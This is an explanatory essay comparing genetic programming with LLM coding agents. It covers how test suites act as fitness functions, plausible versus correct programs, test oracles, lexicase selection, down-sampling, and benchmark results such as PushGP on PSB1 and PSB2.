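# Genetic programming as a precedent for code generation by language models, and test suites as fitness functions

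## Programs, tests and search: the background

A coding agent is a large language model (LLM) that reads files, edits code, runs commands and acts on the results in a loop. Programmers often give an agent a task together with a set of automated tests. The agent edits the code, runs the tests, checks which failed and edits again until they all pass. Genetic programming, a much older method, also makes variants of programs, runs them on tests and builds on the ones that score best. Its researchers have had more than thirty years to learn what goes wrong when tests are the only sign that a program is right. Whether their experience carries over to LLMs matters because agents now write a great deal of code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026 (Montoro, *Claude escribió más del 90%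 del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, 2026). The filing does not define "contribution", and the figure covers everything Claude wrote at one company, whether or not it used tests.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The tests give the agent feedback on each attempt and can also determine when it stops. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends giving the agent a check that returns a pass or a fail, so that the user can walk away instead of watching for mistakes. The user can also install a script that runs the check whenever the agent tries to finish and sends it back to work if the check fails, although after eight refusals in a row the software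 lets the agent stop anyway. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the number of tests passed works well as a stopping rule because the model does not have to judge what is good enough. Much then depends on what the tests can check.

### What a test checks

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. Its specification, the statement of what it should do on every input, has two parts: the output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Often nobody writes the specification down, and it exists only as an intention. Here is an attempt at the function in the language Python:

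```
def sort_list(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    pivot = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in xs if x > pivot]
    return sort_list(smaller) + [pivot] + sort_list(larger)
```

The function returns an empty list unchanged. Otherwise it takes the first number as a pivot, gathers the smaller numbers into one list and the larger numbers into another, sorts both lists by calling itself, and joins them with the pivot in the middle.

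A test consists of one input and a check on what the program does with it. For example, a test might run the function on [3, 1, 2] and check that the output is [1, 2, 3]. A test suite is a collection of tests. Suppose the suite for this function has four tests, with the inputs [], [5], [3, 1, 2] and [9, -4, 0, 7]. The function passes all four but is still wrong. Given [2, 1, 2], it returns [1, 2], because a second number equal to the pivot goes into neither list and is lost. Program repair researchers call such a function plausible, because it passes its tests, but not correct.

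Programmers often judge a suite by its coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the suite executes. (A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision, such as the "if" above.) The single test [3, 1, 2] gives 100% coverage of both lines and branches, because the function keeps calling itself until it reaches an empty list and so takes both paths at the "if". Coverage is good at exposing code that no test has executed, but the fault in this function is a case that the code leaves out, so a coverage tool has no line to mark as missed.

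More tests would help, and a programmer with some experience would certainly include a list with repeated numbers. But any suite of this kind covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, lists of exactly two 32-bit integers. A machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all, and the specification also covers lists of three or three thousand numbers.

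Let X be the set of all inputs and p(x) the output of program p on input x. The program is correct if p(x) meets the specification for every x in X. It passes the suite if p(x) passes the check for each of the suite's inputs x₁, …, xₙ. A correct program passes the suite as long as the checks agree with the specification. To infer that a passing program is correct, we need some further reason to believe that it handles the untested inputs as it handles the tested ones. When a human wrote the program, we usually have such a reason, because the programmer was trying to write a sort. It is less clear how far that reason applies when a search procedure produces the program.

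The condition about the checks can be hard to meet. An oracle decides whether the output for an input is right, and in the four tests above the oracle is the person who worked out each sorted list and typed it in. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the research literature, divides a test into the input, the program, the output and the oracle, and treats the oracle as the difficult part. It gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. It is easy to run the function on 1900, but knowing that "false" is the right answer requires a rule from outside the program, that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

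Checking could be automated with a detailed, machine-readable specification. Developers often lack one, as *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) points out, so they write test cases by hand, which is slow and finds few bugs for the effort. Some oracles are easier to write but miss some faults. For example, a short script can check that a sorting function's output is in ascending order, for any list, without anyone computing the answer first. But a function that always returns an empty list would pass that check, and so would the faulty function above, on every input.

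People can also disagree about the right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines an oracle as what gives the expected result of a test on a particular revision of the software, and notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. For example, many programming languages sort "Zebra" before "apple" by default, because capital letters have lower character codes than lowercase ones. One engineer will call this a bug, while another will call it the documented behaviour.

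Oracles can also malfunction. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system written by an AI agent that used tests to check its work. The main system test started the operating system in an emulator, typed commands into it and compared the resulting text with two expected outputs. The agent ran this test 51 times. It failed 15 times and gave no verdict 4 times, typically because something hung or crashed. Some of the defects were in the testing equipment itself. The test runner had no expected result for one test, so it silently skipped it. *TinyMonOS* ranks a false pass as the most dangerous output an oracle can give, because the agent trusts it and moves on to the next task. A false failure at least makes the agent look again.

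### Searching program space

Program space, the set of all programs that a search method could produce, is far too large to search by the simplest method, which is to test every program in turn and stop at the first that passes.

A very restricted language is enough to show why. Suppose the only instruction is "compare the items at positions i and j, and swap them if they are out of order", and the task is to sort lists of ten items. There are 45 pairs of positions, so there are 45 possible instructions, and any sequence of them is a valid program. There are 45^30, or about 4 × 10^49, programs of 30 instructions. At a billion programs a second, trying them all would take around 10^33 years, and each further instruction multiplies the count by 45. This language has no loops, variables or arithmetic, and the search space is far larger in an ordinary language. The Python function above is a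 little over 200 characters long, and there are about 10^395 strings of 200 printable characters. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many valid programs among them to try.

So a search has to be selective about what it tries, and evolutionary search does this by letting earlier results steer later attempts. It usually starts from a population of random candidates and repeats four steps:

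1. Vary: make new candidates by changing or combining existing ones.
2. Run: execute each candidate.
3. Score: turn its behaviour into a number, using a rule known as the fitness function.
4. Select: keep the better candidates as the material for the next round.

Without the fourth step, the procedure would be little better than drawing candidates at random. Genetic programming, which John Koza established as a field around 1990, is evolutionary search in which the candidates are programs.

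In *Teach Your Computer to Program Itself*, the programmer Frances Buontempo (2021) evolved a solution to FizzBuzz, a common interview question. The program must print the numbers from 1 to 100, replacing multiples of three with "Fizz", multiples of five with "Buzz", and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". The fitness function was a suite of eight tests, which checked, for example, that every third result contained "Fizz" and that every "Fizz" was at a position divisible by three. A candidate scored one point for each test it passed, or minus one if it could not run. With 4,000 candidates over 75 rounds, the search tried at most about 300,000 programs, and after several minutes it found one that solved the problem. The score did not penalise unnecessary code, and the solution was an expression of 81 parts with a good deal of useless material, including a condition equivalent to "if FizzBuzz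 or FizzBuzz, then FizzBuzz".

The example was easier than most programming for two reasons. First, FizzBuzz has only a hundred outputs, so the tests could check every one, and a program that passed all eight tests was correct. Tests for a sorting program cannot cover every possible input. Second, Buontempo had to help the search. It never found the numbers 3, 5 and 15 by itself, so she supplied ready-made checks for divisibility by each, which she describes as cheating. This in effect narrowed the search to a region of program space where solutions were common enough to find.

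### Language models as a source of programs

An LLM cuts program space down too, by a different route. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, often many billions. Developers train it on huge amounts of text, including source code, by adjusting the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. To produce code, the software around the model feeds in a request. The model returns a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. This continues until the model produces a marker for the end. The probability of getting a particular program with tokens t₁, …, tₙ in answer to a request r is the product of the separate steps:

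P(t₁, …, tₙ | r) = P(t₁ | r) × P(t₂ | r, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | r, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Because the picking is partly random, the same request can yield different programs on different occasions, so a model can serve as a source of variants. The variants cluster heavily around the sort of code people write. Suppose a correct sorting function takes 80 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9. The model would then produce that exact function about once in 4,600 attempts, against once in 10^395 for characters drawn blindly. (The comparison flatters the LLM somewhat, since genetic programming does not draw characters blindly either.)

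This procedure never runs the program. A model may well produce the function that loses repeated numbers, which looks much like a textbook sort, and unless the model recognises the fault in the text, nothing shows that the function is wrong. A model needs tools to run code. Anthropic describes its agent as a model plus a harness, a surrounding layer of software that lets the model open files, edit them and execute commands, and returns the results as text. A failed test then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next edit.

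Developers can also train the model to test its code. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) explained that the model behind its coding agent, Codex, was trained on real coding tasks with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. One result was a model that can run tests repeatedly until they pass. If the reward depends on passing tests, then tests help to select the model's habits as well as the individual programs it writes.

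Genetic programming and coding agents produce variants in very different ways. Genetic programming shuffles fragments of code without regard to their purpose, while a coding agent draws on an enormous body of human programming and can read the task, the error messages and often the tests themselves. But when tests are the only basis for selection, both methods keep whatever passes, and neither gets feedback on inputs that the suite leaves out. That is a reason to expect the same failures from both. However, an LLM may start so close to sensible programs that the old failures become rare, or its ability to read the tests may cause new ones.

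## How genetic programming searches for programs

Researchers began searching for programs by trial and error in the 1950s. In 1958 Friedberg described a learning machine in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. For each location in its program, the machine tracked which instruction had most often gone with a successful result, and favoured that one. Friedberg reported limited success, on tasks about as hard as adding two numbers. Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, compared the machine with versions that lacked the scoring mechanism, and found that scoring individual instructions can help. The weakness of this approach is that an instruction is seldom good or bad by itself, because its effect depends on the instructions around it.

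Cramer (1985) scored whole programs instead, and evolved short functions that multiply two numbers. At first each program was a list of integers, which a decoder turned into code. Any sufficiently long list gave a valid program, but the meaning of an integer depended so heavily on its position that a small change could produce a completely different program. Cramer therefore wrote programs as trees and made new ones by swapping branches. *An Improved Representation For Evolving Programs* (Withall, Hinde and Stone) credits John Koza with popularising the field through a 1989 paper and a series of books that began with *Genetic Programming* (1992). Koza also wrote programs as trees. The user lists the functions, variables and constants that a program may contain, and the search assembles them. The functions must accept any input they might receive, so Koza's version of division returns 1 when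 the divisor is zero instead of stopping with an error.

### One generation by hand

Suppose the target is x² + x + 1 and the tests are the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with their correct outputs. The search receives these five pairs but not the formula. It may use addition, multiplication, the variable x and the constant 1. A real search would start from hundreds or thousands of random expressions, but four are enough here:

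| Candidate | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | |
| A = x·x + 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| B = x + 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| C = x·x + x | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| D = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The fitness function adds up the absolute errors, so a lower total is better. For A the sum is 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6. C has the lowest total even though it gets every answer wrong, because it is always off by 1. If the score were the number of tests passed, D would come first with two and C last with none. The user has to decide how to give partial credit, and that decision affects which programs survive.

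The next step is to choose parents. A common method, tournament selection, draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best. If each tournament draws two candidates, possibly the same one twice, and breaks ties with a coin toss, then on average C wins 7 tournaments in 16, A wins 5, and B and D win 2 each. Weak candidates can therefore still become parents, which is useful here because B has one of the two worst scores but contains the piece that A lacks.

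Crossover copies one parent and replaces a random branch of the copy with a random branch from the other parent. In this case the whole of B takes the place of the constant in A:

```
  A = x·x + 1        B = x + 1        child = x·x + (x + 1)

       +                 +                     +
     /   \             /   \                /     \
    ×     1           x     1              ×       +
   / \                                    / \     / \
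  x   x                                  x   x   x   1
```

The child is x² + x + 1, which has zero total error, so the search stops. Otherwise, the children would become the next population, and the cycle would repeat until some program had zero total error or the budget ran out.

This crossover was less lucky than it may look. A has five nodes (the points of the tree, each a function, variable or constant) and B has three, so there are 15 ways to put a branch of B into A. Three of them reach the target. One is this crossover, and the other two replace one x in x·x with B, which gives (x + 1)·x + 1, the same function. Of the remaining 12, one gives C, three leave A unchanged, and eight make it worse. Over all choices of parents and branches, about one crossover in 35 reaches the target.

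Mutation replaces a random branch with newly generated code. It could also solve this problem, for example by changing the last x in C to x + 1, but it would have to generate x + 1 by chance, while crossover copied it from B.

### Why most random changes do harm

Although A was far from a solution, more than half of its possible crossovers with B made it worse. A random change can break more in a program that is closer to correct.

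This is easy to see in Push, a language that researchers designed for genetic programming. Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf (2021), in *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms*, surveyed 54 papers and found that 37 of them used programs of this kind, which keep their data on stacks. A stack is a pile of values: an instruction takes its inputs from the top and puts its result back there. Push has a separate stack for each type of data, such as integers or strings. In simplified notation, a Push program for x² + x + 1 is

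x x × x 1 + +

The program `x x * x 1 + +` puts x on the stack twice and multiplies, leaving x². It then adds x and 1, and the final instruction adds the two results to give x² + x + 1. The output is the value on top of the stack. If an instruction finds too few values on the stack, the interpreter skips it, so nearly any sequence of instructions will run. Deleting any one of this program's seven instructions leaves a program that runs but computes the wrong function: 2x + 1 in three cases, x + 1 in two, and x² + 1 and x² + x in one each.

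Programs in ordinary languages are more fragile. One way to evolve Python is to store each program as a list of numbers and translate it into code using a grammar, a set of rules for building valid code. Sobania and colleagues give an example in which 16 numbers produce a function that returns the smallest of four integers. The first number is 12. The grammar offers five kinds of statement there, and 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, which selects an assignment to an integer variable. If the 12 is changed to 13, the remainder is 3, which selects an "if" statement. The second number, which used to choose the variable, now supplies the condition. Every later number also changes its role, and the list runs out in the middle of an expression, leaving the program incomplete. Sobania and colleagues cite an experiment that started from correct programs in this form and replaced one number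 at a time. After only a few replacements, a high percentage of the results were invalid. Many systems avoid this problem by storing the grammar's choices as a tree.

Surplus code gives a program some protection against damage. Suppose a program depends on seven instructions, and the variation step replaces one instruction at random. The change always hits something important if the program contains only those seven, but does so only one time in ten if it also contains 63 useless instructions. The padded program scores no better, but more of its offspring work as well as it does, so padding tends to spread through the population. Researchers call this growth in program size without a matching gain in score bloat. Spector and Helmuth (2013), in *ULTRA! Uniform Linear Transformation with Repair and Alternation in Genetic Programming*, attribute bloat to protection against crossover, and favour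 operators that are about equally likely to change each part of a program. The seven instructions then face the same risk regardless of how much padding surrounds them.

Bloat makes programs slower to run and harder to read, as with Buontempo's 81-part FizzBuzz. It may also affect correctness. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, removed pieces of evolved programs when doing so didn't change the errors on the training tests. The shorter programs were more likely to be right on new inputs, so some of the removed code evidently affected the results on those inputs.

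### A working system: PushGP

PushGP is the genetic programming system that evolves Push programs. In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025), it evolves a population of 1,000 programs for up to 1,200 generations and makes every child by mutation, without crossover.

The mutation operator comes from Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2018), in *Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion*. It goes through the parent's instructions and, with probability 0.09 at each, inserts a random new instruction before or after it. Then it goes through the enlarged program and deletes each instruction with a fixed probability d. To keep the average length the same, the two steps have to cancel out. With an addition rate a, this requires

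(1 + a)(1 − d) = 1, so d = a / (1 + a)

For a = 0.09, d is about 0.083. A parent with 100 instructions will on average gain nine and lose nine.

Older mutation operators replaced one instruction with another in the same place. Separating replacement into deletion and insertion gives the search more ways to reach a better program. For example, say a program ABC would improve if it became ADC, but would fail if it lost A or C. Replacement can produce ADC only by changing B to D directly. With separate steps, the search can also pass through AC, ABDC or ADBC, any of which might score well enough to survive.

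Helmuth and colleagues tested the operator on 25 introductory programming tasks. Compared with an earlier mixture of crossover and mutation, it succeeded significantly more often on nine tasks and significantly less often on none. On a task that asks for the average of a list of numbers, successful runs rose from 43 to 88 out of 100. Part of the gain came from changing more of each program. The earlier mixture used a mutation rate of 0.01, and ordinary replacement at a rate of 0.09 also beat it, though on fewer tasks. Still, the best methods in this comparison did not combine programs, which is some evidence against the intuitive idea that evolution works by combining good parts from two parents.

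A variant that deleted less, and so let programs grow, did worse. On one text-formatting task it succeeded 12 times in 100, compared with 61 for the balanced version. The best mutation rate varies by task, and according to *Effective Adaptive Mutation Rates for Program Synthesis* (2024), doubling or halving the usual rate sometimes helps.

At these rates, mutation often breaks long programs. If a program depends on seven instructions, about 55% of its children keep all seven after deletion, but if it depends on 33, only about 6% keep them all. Insertions can break some of the remaining children. The search can still succeed only because it makes a thousand children in each generation and selection discards the failures.

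PushGP uses lexicase selection, which considers the tests one at a time in random order rather than adding up the errors. Hernandez and colleagues used a down-sampled form, in which each generation sees only a quarter of the tests. With 200 tests, each generation uses 50, so a full run with 1,000 programs per generation and 1,200 generations requires 1,000 × 1,200 × 50 = 60 million program executions. Using all 200 tests, the same number of executions would cover only 300 generations. *Problem-solving benefits of down-sampled lexicase selection* (2021) attributes the advantage of down-sampling to the additional programs the search can examine with the executions it saves.

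### Results on the standard benchmarks

Software developers often write tests before they write the code. In a doctoral thesis, Helmuth (2015) proposed that genetic programming could then write the code, and imagined it eventually producing large pieces of software. *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) collected 29 programming exercises for beginners, now known as PSB1, to measure progress. The easiest is to add two numbers. One of the hardest, Word Stats, is to report the number of words of each length in a file, the number of sentences and the average sentence length.

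Each task comes with between 25 and 200 tests for the search to use, and usually about ten times as many held-out tests. A run succeeds only if it produces a program that passes every test in both sets. Researchers generally do 100 runs per task and call a task solved if at least one run succeeds. This standard is lenient. In the original experiments, PushGP met it on For Loop Index, a task that asks for the numbers from a start to an end in fixed steps, with one successful run out of 100.

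PushGP solved 22 of the 29 tasks with lexicase selection and 13 with tournament selection. Helmuth and Kelly (2021) report in *PSB2* that by 2021 it had solved 25, and that its average number of successes per 100 runs had risen from 23 to 42. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021), which compares genetic programming with an early LLM coding assistant, lists 25 tasks solved by stack-based systems, 25 by systems that use grammars, and 7 by linear systems, whose programs work on numbered registers much as machine code does.

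The survey by Sobania and colleagues found that every task except Collatz Numbers, Wallis Pi and Word Stats had been solved by at least one system. The survey covered only evolutionary methods. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) had already reported the first success on Collatz Numbers, using a search that repeatedly alters a program but is not genetic programming. The survey also found that genetic programming did well on tasks where getting from input to output was simple, and worse where a program had to repeat steps or solve several subproblems.

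Since many of these tasks had become too easy, Helmuth and Kelly assembled a second set, PSB2, with 25 harder tasks from programming websites and undergraduate courses. They left out any task on which PushGP succeeded in more than 60% of runs, so the low scores on PSB2 partly reflect how they chose the tasks. PushGP solved 13 of the 25 with standard lexicase selection and 17 with the down-sampled form. Hernandez and colleagues also reached 17 in their own runs. The table gives some example tasks, with the smallest solution that Helmuth and Kelly found for each.

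| Task | What the program must do | Successes in 100 runs, standard | Successes in 100 runs, down-sampled | Instructions in smallest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution Cipher | Decode a message, given the cipher | 60 | 77 | 9 |
| Middle Character | Return the middle one or two characters of a string | 57 | 75 | 10 |
| Fuel Cost | Divide each number by 3, round down, subtract 2, and add up the results | 50 | 56 | 9 |
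| Fizz Buzz | Give the FizzBuzz answer for one number | 25 | 82 | 19 |
| Coin Sums | Make an amount from the fewest US coins | 2 | 17 | 33 |
| Camel Case | Turn "camel-case" into "camelCase" | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Spin Words | Reverse every word of five or more letters | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Vector Distance | Find the distance between two points | 0 | 0 | none found |

Hernandez and colleagues' runs solved 17 tasks, but only five of them in more than half of the runs, and the rest in fewer than 20 runs out of 100. The tasks that are hard for genetic programming are not always hard for people. For example, most programmers would find Vector Distance much easier than Coin Sums.

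The runs are also slow. Helmuth and Kelly's took about 305 seconds per generation on Fuel Cost, so a run that used all 300 generations needed about 25 hours. The user gives PushGP some help by choosing the relevant data types and constants. For Fizz Buzz, the constants include the three words to print and the numbers 3 and 5. (Buontempo's much smaller search needed more help, in the form of ready-made divisibility checks.) Helmuth and Kelly nevertheless gave PushGP every available instruction for the chosen data types, between 79 and 184 items per task, because picking out the useful ones in advance would have done part of the search for it.

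The search does far better than random guessing. For the Fuel Cost task, it had 117 items to choose from, which can form about 4 × 10^18 sequences of nine items. Programs longer than nine items can also solve the task, so correct programs are not as rare as that figure suggests, but half of the runs still found one within 300,000 candidates.

The programs are small. The smallest solutions Helmuth and Spector found had 4 to 52 instructions on PSB1, after a procedure stripped out excess code, and 9 to 33 on PSB2. Most systems write one function at a time and leave the structure of a larger program to people. Push is of little use outside research. Some systems evolve code in ordinary languages such as Python, but the survey by Sobania and colleagues found that this code looked very different from what people write. A programmer would have a hard time reading it to check it beyond the tests.

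## Test suites as fitness functions: what guides the search

At the start of a run nearly every candidate program is wrong, so the search can make progress only if the scores separate the more promising wrong programs from the rest. A test suite therefore has to guide the search towards better programs as well as determine when it can stop. A suite that covered every possible input but reported only whether every test passed would identify a correct program perfectly, but it would give almost no help in finding one.

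### Three ways to score a program

Suppose a suite has the inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct outputs y₁, …, yₙ. The simplest fitness function counts the tests that program p passes:

passes(p) = the number of tests i for which p(xᵢ) = yᵢ

Another adds up the errors, so that a near miss costs less than a wild answer:

error(p) = |p(x₁) − y₁| + … + |p(xₙ) − yₙ|

The last option is to keep the result of each test separate:

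results(p) = (e₁, …, eₙ), where eᵢ = |p(xᵢ) − yᵢ|

If the tests give only a pass or a fail, each eᵢ is 0 or 1. The results form a list rather than a single number, so the selection step needs a rule for comparing lists.

Here are the four candidates for x² + x + 1 again, scored in all three ways:

| Candidate | Errors at x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Total error | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = x·x + 1 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 6 | 1 |
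| B = x + 1 | 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 | 10 | 1 |
| C = x·x + x | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0 |
| D = 1 | 2, 0, 0, 2, 6 | 10 | 2 |

Counting passes ranks D first and C last, even though C only needs 1 added to be correct. D passes two tests because x² + x + 1 happens to equal 1 at both −1 and 0. If the search holds tournaments between two random candidates, then out of every 16, switching from summed error to counting passes reduces C's wins from seven to one and raises D's from two to seven, on average. Counting passes treats an answer off by 1 the same as one off by a million, and gives full credit for a right answer reached by accident.

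Summed error is also flawed, because a program can be close to a solution while its outputs are far from correct. The program x·x + x + 1000 needs only one constant changed, but its total error is 4,995, far worse than D's. Tests with large outputs can also dominate the sum. Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014), in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, evolved programs to compute the factorials of 1 to 10, which range from 1 to 3,628,800. In some runs they rescaled the errors to even out the influence of the tests. Many of those runs filled up with programs consisting of a single instruction that did nothing, probably because returning the input unchanged scored better than most random programs.

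Any total also hides which tests a program did well on. B and D both have an error of 10, but B is exact only at 0, while D is exact at both −1 and 0 and far off at 2. La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017) point out in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* that averaging treats all tests as equally informative. A search that averages may therefore lose the only program that does well on a difficult test if that program does badly on others.

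### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection avoids the total by using the tests one at a time as filters. To choose a parent, it takes these steps:

1. Start with the whole population and put the tests in random order.
2. Take the next test and keep only the candidates with the lowest error on it.
3. Repeat step 2 until one candidate is left, and make it the parent.
4. If the tests run out first, pick one of the remaining candidates at random.

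Lexicase selection reshuffles the tests each time it selects a parent, so each test sometimes comes first. A candidate that fails a test stays in the pool as long as no other remaining candidate does better on it.

Suppose the order begins with x = 0 and x = 2. At x = 0, C has an error of 1 and the other three have none, so C drops out. At x = 2, the errors of A, B and D are 2, 4 and 6, so A becomes the parent. If x = −1 had come first, D would have been selected immediately.

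La Cava and colleagues give a formula for the probability of each outcome. Let S be the set of candidates still in contention and T the set of tests not yet used. Then

P(p | S, T) = (1/|T|) × Σ P(p | Sₜ, T without t)

where the sum runs over the tests t on which p has the lowest error in S, alone or tied, and Sₜ is the set of candidates that survive t. The probability is 1 if p is the only candidate left, and 1/|S| if no tests are left. For the four candidates, this gives:

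| First test | Candidates left after it | Parent in the end |
|---|---|---|
| x = −2 | C | C |
| x = −1 | D | D |
| x = 0 | A, B, D | A with probability 2/3, D with 1/3 |
| x = 1 | A, B, C | C with probability 2/3, A with 1/3 |
| x = 2 | C | C |

Each of the five tests is equally likely to come first, so the probability of choosing C is (1 + 2/3 + 1)/5 = 8/15. The same calculation gives 4/15 for D and 3/15 for A.

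Lexicase never chooses B, because A is at least as good on every test and better on two. La Cava and colleagues prove that, in general, lexicase cannot select a program if another in the population does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. In this example the rule excludes a useful parent, since B contains the x + 1 that completed A in the crossover described earlier. The search can still reach the target in other ways, such as by replacing x·x in A with the whole of C.

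Lexicase also depends on what each test returns. If these five tests returned only pass or fail, lexicase would choose D every time, because D passes every test that any other candidate passes and is the only one to pass at x = −1.

With more tests and a larger population, pass/fail results can be enough to guide the search. Helmuth, Spector and Matheson compared lexicase and tournament selection on problems where a solution must do as well as possible on every test. For plain tournament selection, the table shows the best result achieved with any tournament size.

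| Problem | Tests | Successful runs, lexicase | Successful runs, best tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problem, first version | 27 | 99 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Algebra problem, second version | 27 | 100 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| Circuit that multiplies two 3-bit numbers | 64 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Factorial | 10 | 51 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Count the characters, words and lines in a file | 242 | 11 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

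The algebra problem asks for an expression, built from a single given operation, that returns the right one of its inputs in all 27 cases. Each test gave only a pass or a fail, so lexicase's advantage came entirely from using *which* tests a program passed. A simpler method uses some of the same information. It gives each test one point and divides that point among the programs that pass, so a test that few programs pass is worth more to each of them. With tournaments based on this score, up to 73 of 100 runs succeeded on the first version of the problem and up to 88 on the second.

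One explanation for these results is that lexicase keeps specialists, programs that do very well on some tests and badly on others. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2020) found that lexicase performed worse when they prevented it from selecting specialists. Lexicase is slower than tournament selection, however. A generation took about twice as long on the algebra problems, and on the multiplication circuit it took 464 seconds, compared with 25 to 71 seconds for tournaments.

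Lexicase works less well when errors can take any value, as in fitting a formula to measurements. Two programs rarely tie in that case, so the first test usually determines which one is selected. A variant called epsilon-lexicase keeps every candidate whose error on a test is within a threshold of the best. La Cava and colleagues set the threshold for each test from the spread of errors in the population, so it shrinks as the programs' errors on that test become more similar.

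### Down-sampling

Running the candidates usually takes more computing time than choosing among them, according to *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023). Down-sampling reduces that time by running each generation on a new random sample of the tests, and the saved executions can be used to examine more programs. When a candidate passes every test in the sample, the system runs it on the full suite, and the search continues if the candidate fails.

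The samples can be very small. *Problem-solving benefits of down-sampled lexicase selection* compared sample sizes on 12 programming tasks, allowing the same number of program executions for each size. An average of 64.5 runs in 100 succeeded with the full suite, 78.6 with 5% of the tests, and 79.8 with 2%, which was often just two tests per generation. With 1%, the search did very well on seven tasks but worse than with any other sample size on the other five. One difficulty with so few tests is that candidates pass them by luck. If the sample is a single test with a true-or-false answer, half of a population that guesses at random will pass, and the system then has to run all of those programs on the full suite.

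The sample of tests has to change between generations. On a task called Double Letters, 72 of 100 runs succeeded when each generation used a new sample of ten tests, but only four succeeded when every generation used the same ten. A program that fails on an input outside the current sample may be tested on that input a few generations later, whereas a fixed sample never exposes the fault. The size of the full suite also matters. Hernandez and colleagues found that PushGP solved fewer tasks with 50 tests than with 200.

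A random sample may leave out an important test for several generations, and the programs that specialise in it may die out in the meantime. It may also include several tests that measure much the same thing. Boldi, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection*, addressed both problems by choosing tests that differ in which programs pass them. They define the distance between two tests as the number of programs that pass one but not the other. Their method starts with a random test and repeatedly adds the test farthest from its nearest neighbour in the sample.

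In the example with A to D, no program passes at x = −2, 1 or 2, so the distance between any two of those tests is zero. A sample of three tests would always consist of x = −1, x = 0 and one of the other three. Measuring the distances exactly would mean running every program on every test, which sampling is meant to avoid, so Boldi and colleagues estimate them from a small sample of the parents, for example ten out of 1,000. This method significantly outperformed random sampling on eight programming tasks with two genetic programming systems.

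Down-sampling may also reduce the need for lexicase. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) compared tournaments with epsilon-lexicase on seven problems that involve fitting a formula to data. With down-sampling, tournaments performed about as well and ran much faster. I would not expect this result to carry over automatically to programming tasks, because a formula with small errors can still be useful, while a program normally has to pass every test.

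### Plateaus and stepping stones

A fitness function can guide a search only where changes to a program change its score. A plateau is a region of program space where programs one variation step apart all have the same score. Selection has no basis for favouring any of them, so the search moves at random. Coarse scores produce larger plateaus. Five tests give only six possible pass counts, but 32 possible lists of passes and fails, and many more possible lists of errors.

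A stepping stone is an intermediate program from which variation can reach a better one. Suppose a solution needs seven particular instructions in order, chosen from 100. Guessing all seven at once takes 100^7, or 10^14, attempts on average. If the score rose with each correct instruction and the search kept its gains, each partly correct program would be a stepping stone, and the search would need about 100 attempts per instruction, or 700 in all. Real programs are harder to find one instruction at a time, because the effect of each instruction depends on the others.

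In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested how much intermediate steps matter using Avida, software in which programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not do any logic. Programs ran faster if they performed any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 bits. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and returns a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. A program got no speed increase for a partly correct result, even if 31 of the 32 bits were right.

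EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine operations earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. The runs that rewarded only EQU tested more programs, about 21.5 million each on average compared with 12.2 million, so a lack of attempts does not explain the difference. Zero successes in 50 makes a success rate above about 6% unlikely for runs of this length, though it does not show that EQU could never evolve this way.

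No particular simpler operation had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. The researchers also ran 360 populations with one or two of the simpler operations unrewarded, covering every such combination. EQU evolved in 124 of them, or 34%, compared with 46% when every operation was rewarded, a difference that could be due to chance.

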